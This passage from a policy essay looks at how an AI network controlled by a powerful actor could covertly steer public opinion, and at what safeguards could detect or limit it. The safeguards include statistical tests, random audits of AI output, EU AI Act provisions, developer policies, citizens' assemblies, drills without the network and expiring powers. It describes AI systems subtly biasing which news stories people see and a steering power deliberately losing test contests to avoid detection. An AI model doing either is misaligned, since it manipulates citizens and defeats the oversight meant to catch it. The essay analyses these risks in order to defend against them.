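The decision condition is the hardest to test, because it depends on what the government would have done if people's unsteered opinions had been different. Ordinary polls are little help, because they record opinions after any steering.

The second survey in a deliberative poll gives a rough estimate of unsteered opinion. Researchers could check whether policy moved towards it over the following years. They could also look for events that changed opinion for reasons outside the steering power's control, and check whether policy followed. In 2010, Germany's parliament extended the lives of the country's nuclear power stations by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, public opposition grew, the government took eight reactors out of service, and parliament voted to close the rest by 2022.

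Such events are rare and hard to interpret. German ministers may have been responding to the accident itself as well as to the voters. A network that selects the news could also determine how frightening an accident seemed, and so whether there was any change of opinion to study.

### Has the public ever reversed a decision against a powerful opponent?

The German closures are also evidence of control, because the companies that owned the reactors opposed them and later won about €2.4 billion in compensation. But the closures show only that the public can overrule electricity companies. The imagined citizens might overrule builders, banks and teachers' unions for a century without overruling the network. Investigators should therefore list the country's most powerful interests and look for a case in which the public overruled each one.

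A run of failures is convincing only when it is long. Suppose that in a working democracy the public wins one in five contests against a certain interest, and that the contests are independent. The public would still lose five in a row about 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5), but 20 in a row only about 1 per cent of the time. A power that stops contests from arising would leave investigators nothing to count, and one that suspected a test might deliberately lose a dispute it did not care about.

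A quicker test would be a drill in which the government would try to pay pensions, collect taxes and answer letters for one month without the network. If it failed, parliament could not overrule the network, whatever voters wanted. The drill measures only this kind of dependence, but it doesn't require anyone to guess what people would think under other conditions.

### Measuring influence across a society

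These tests take years. Kulveit and colleagues propose statistics that governments or researchers could collect regularly and that might reveal a trend before any of the four conditions fails.

| System | Proposed measures | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; spending by AI without supervision | A network can have a small share of the economy and still select everyone's news |
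| Culture | The share of popular content created mainly by AI; the number and depth of people's relationships with AI systems | People may write the articles while AI decides who reads them |
| Politics | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; how well democratic procedures affect outcomes | Laws may become complicated for other reasons, and steered voters may get what they ask for |

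Most of these statistics measure how much AI does, which is easier to count than how much influence people have. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a way to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. They also note that many of these systems have no external standard for comparison.

A definition of control would help interpret the numbers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. To be in control, a person or group must be able to set and change goals. They also need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Anyone or anything they rely on must have goals that fit theirs.

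On this account, asking whether people are in control makes little sense without saying which people and at what level. A delivery company can lose control of one truck and still deliver the goods in another, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, it loses control of deliveries too. In the imagined country, the nurse controls her career and the public controls school hours, but neither controls who supervises the network. A researcher who averaged across issues could miss this. If the public got its way on 95 issues out of 100, the researcher might call the country very democratic without noticing that all five defeats were about the network.

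Chin and colleagues suggest that outsiders check random samples of what a company's AI system shows its users, to detect influence that is tiny for each person but moves a whole population. Suppose an assistant should choose equally between favourable and unfavourable stories about the board, but chooses unfavourable ones 52 per cent of the time. A user who sees 100 stories cannot detect this, because chance alone produces a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In a sample of 100,000 stories, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points, so the bias would be obvious. Someone still has to decide which stories are unfavourable, and the sample would not include stories the assistant never showed anyone.

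### What the law protects

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known ban on manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later, as Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, reports. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

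- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The result causes significant harm to a person or group, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban is broad in some respects. It covers manipulation that people notice but cannot resist, and systems that learned to manipulate during training without anyone intending it. The Commission also takes into account effects on how people form opinions. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

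But the Commission reads the ban narrowly because the fines are so high, and it excludes "a minor influence". If assistants change how one voter in a hundred votes, most voters have experienced no more than a minor influence, even if the change reverses the referendum's result. The kinds of harm covered are a further obstacle. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists physical, psychological and financial harm, and a citizen who loses interest in the board suffers none of these. It also remarks that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without significantly harming them. Denemark's *Regulating the Unseen* (2025), which applies the ban to disinformation, calls "significant harm" ambiguous.

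A lawyer could argue that the harm falls on the whole public. The guidelines do treat scale and cumulative effects as relevant, and they name elections as a sensitive context. Even if a court accepted this argument, the ban would cover only steering that distorts people's decisions. A network that kept the board's supporters from finding one another might not be covered, because it could leave each supporter's judgement intact.

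Lawmakers can write a ban that does not require proof of significant harm. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), new bans that apply from 2 December 2026 cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider can break them by selling a system that foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule could forbid assistants from secretly favouring one side of a political question. This rule would be much harder to apply, because people disagree more about what counts as a biased answer than about what counts as an intimate image.

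Other parts of the AI Act come closer to protecting a people. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, although the owner of the network would deny that purpose. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must already address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation. The voluntary code of practice for these providers describes that risk partly as distorting the beliefs of large populations, so it fits soft dictatorship better than Article 5 does. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's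 signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

There is little enforcement of the Act to judge so far, since the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing it only on 2 August 2026. The Commission had already opened an investigation into sexual images that X's Grok tool had produced, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* adds that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the authorities, and that people can report suspected breaches through a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool is likely to be more useful against covert steering, because steered citizens would not know they had anything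 to complain about.

### What developers promise

The large AI developers have their own rules on manipulation, and these have moved in different directions. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, treated persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk to measure before releasing a model. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold concerns models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm.

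Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes a test similar to John Christman's. Claude should suspect that it is manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects them to be upset when they find out. The constitution also forbids Claude from helping anyone seize sweeping and illegitimate control over society. Chin and colleagues report that xAI measures its models' tendency to deceive and flatter users.

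These policies mostly guard against outsiders who misuse a model and models that misbehave. They offer less protection against a developer who wants to steer people, because the developer writes the policy and can change it, as OpenAI did. But employees can cite published rules when their company breaks them, and outsiders can compare the rules with what the models do. A secret instruction to belittle the elected board would clearly breach Anthropic's rule, but people could object only if they discovered it.

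### Institutions that help people decide together

A citizens' assembly works like a deliberative poll, except that its members also make recommendations. In 2017, 64 per cent of the members of a 99-citizen Irish assembly recommended allowing abortion for any reason. The following year, 66 per cent of referendum voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Organisers choose an assembly's members by lot, so a steering power would find it hard to groom or bribe them in advance.

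The government usually decides what a citizens' assembly discusses and what happens afterwards. In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia recommended a new electoral system. Nearly 58 per cent of voters supported it in a referendum, but the provincial government had set the threshold at 60 per cent, so the system did not change. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens has been able to choose topics for assemblies since 2019, and parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations. The imagined country would need something similar, or an assembly might never get to discuss the elected board.

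AI could make this kind of deliberation cheap enough to include millions of people. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early experiment in 2024. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predictions using a voting rule and showed the group the best-ranked statements. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided.

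People may not want to take part in deliberation run by AI. In a 2025 experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join it than deliberation run by humans, and expected it to be worse.

The participants' reluctance may be reasonable. If a group would accept either "supervision of the network should improve" or "voters should elect a supervisory board", whoever runs the mediator can choose between them without misrepresenting anybody. This is a form of agenda control. Groups could reduce the risk by using several independent mediators on the same set of opinions and publishing all the drafts.

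Independence requires more than one supplier. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88 per cent of the business market for language models in late 2025. They suggest stricter duties for AI companies as their importance grows, similar to the rules for global banks. The most important banks must hold larger reserves, and regulators keep the highest category empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. However, several suppliers might all oppose an elected board, just as rival networks might.

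Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) goes further and recommends changing how people vote. In most elections, a voter can name only one candidate, which records very little of what she wants. Under approval voting, she can support as many as she likes. The Schulze method, which Tessler's system also used, lets her rank all the options and compares them in pairs. Forethought also favours choosing decision-makers by lot, and using AI to inform voters and record their views in more detail. It warns that voting rules are hard to change because any change shifts the balance of power. Better rules would make it harder to exploit a split vote, but they would not correct for opinions that had been steered.

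### Safeguards that the steering power can steer

A power that controls AI advice or influences public opinion can disable any safeguard that depends on that advice or opinion. For example, an untrustworthy assistant could tell users that assistants are trustworthy, and manipulation could sway a referendum on whether voters have been manipulated.

Forethought proposes an independent agency to rate AI models by how well they help users form correct beliefs and make good decisions. Forethought also thinks people are more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. That may be true where many advisers compete, but in the imagined country even the agency's staff would use the network. People may also become less vigilant. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which people who had used AI tools to detect misinformation became worse at detecting it once the tools were gone.

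Giving the public more power does not solve the problem either. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because it would expose the state more directly to harmful changes in culture. If the state regulates culture to prevent those changes, it gains power over how citizens understand the world.

| Safeguard | Dependence on AI advice | Dependence on public opinion |
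|---|---|---|
| AI-mediated deliberation | High | High |
| Agency that rates AI models | High if its staff use the models they rate | Moderate, since people must trust its ratings |
| Referendum | Moderate, since voters consult assistants | High |
| Citizens' assembly | Low if members work without assistants | Moderate, since members arrive with existing opinions |
| Ban on manipulation | Low if people investigate | Low once in force, but parliament can repeal it |
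| Random checks of AI output | Low if people classify the samples | Low |
| Powers that expire | Low | Moderate, since renewal needs a vote |
| Drills without the network | Low | Low |

The safeguards that depend least on either are simple procedures that take effect on a fixed date, whatever people think at the time. Examples include drills without the network, hand-counted paper ballots, and random checks by people. Foreign inspectors who use different AI systems could add another check, though they might serve their own governments' interests.

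Expiry dates are especially useful because the network's owner can protect permanent powers just by keeping the board off the ballot, but if those powers lapse every four years unless voters renew them, the network has to win every vote. In the earlier illustrative figures, an actor that could shift opinion by three points won a single vote 73 per cent of the time, but it would win five renewals in a row only about 21 per cent of the time. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is a precedent for temporary arrangements. Forethought notes that Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later.

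An expiry date is not a credible threat if the country cannot run without the network, so the country also needs drills in running without it. Even then, the date offers little protection against a power that can win nearly every vote. A steered parliament could abolish the expiry date unless the constitution made this difficult.

A society can rely on checks that are each open to influence, provided that different people can influence different checks. Suppose four checks each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing the steering in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7^4, or about 24 per cent. If all four rely on the network for their information, they will tend to fail together, and that chance could be as high as 70 per cent.

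A country has to adopt all of these safeguards while its people can still decide to, and then maintain them despite the burden. A month-long drill without the network would be slow, expensive and irritating, and after twenty successful drills many citizens would sincerely want to cancel the next one.
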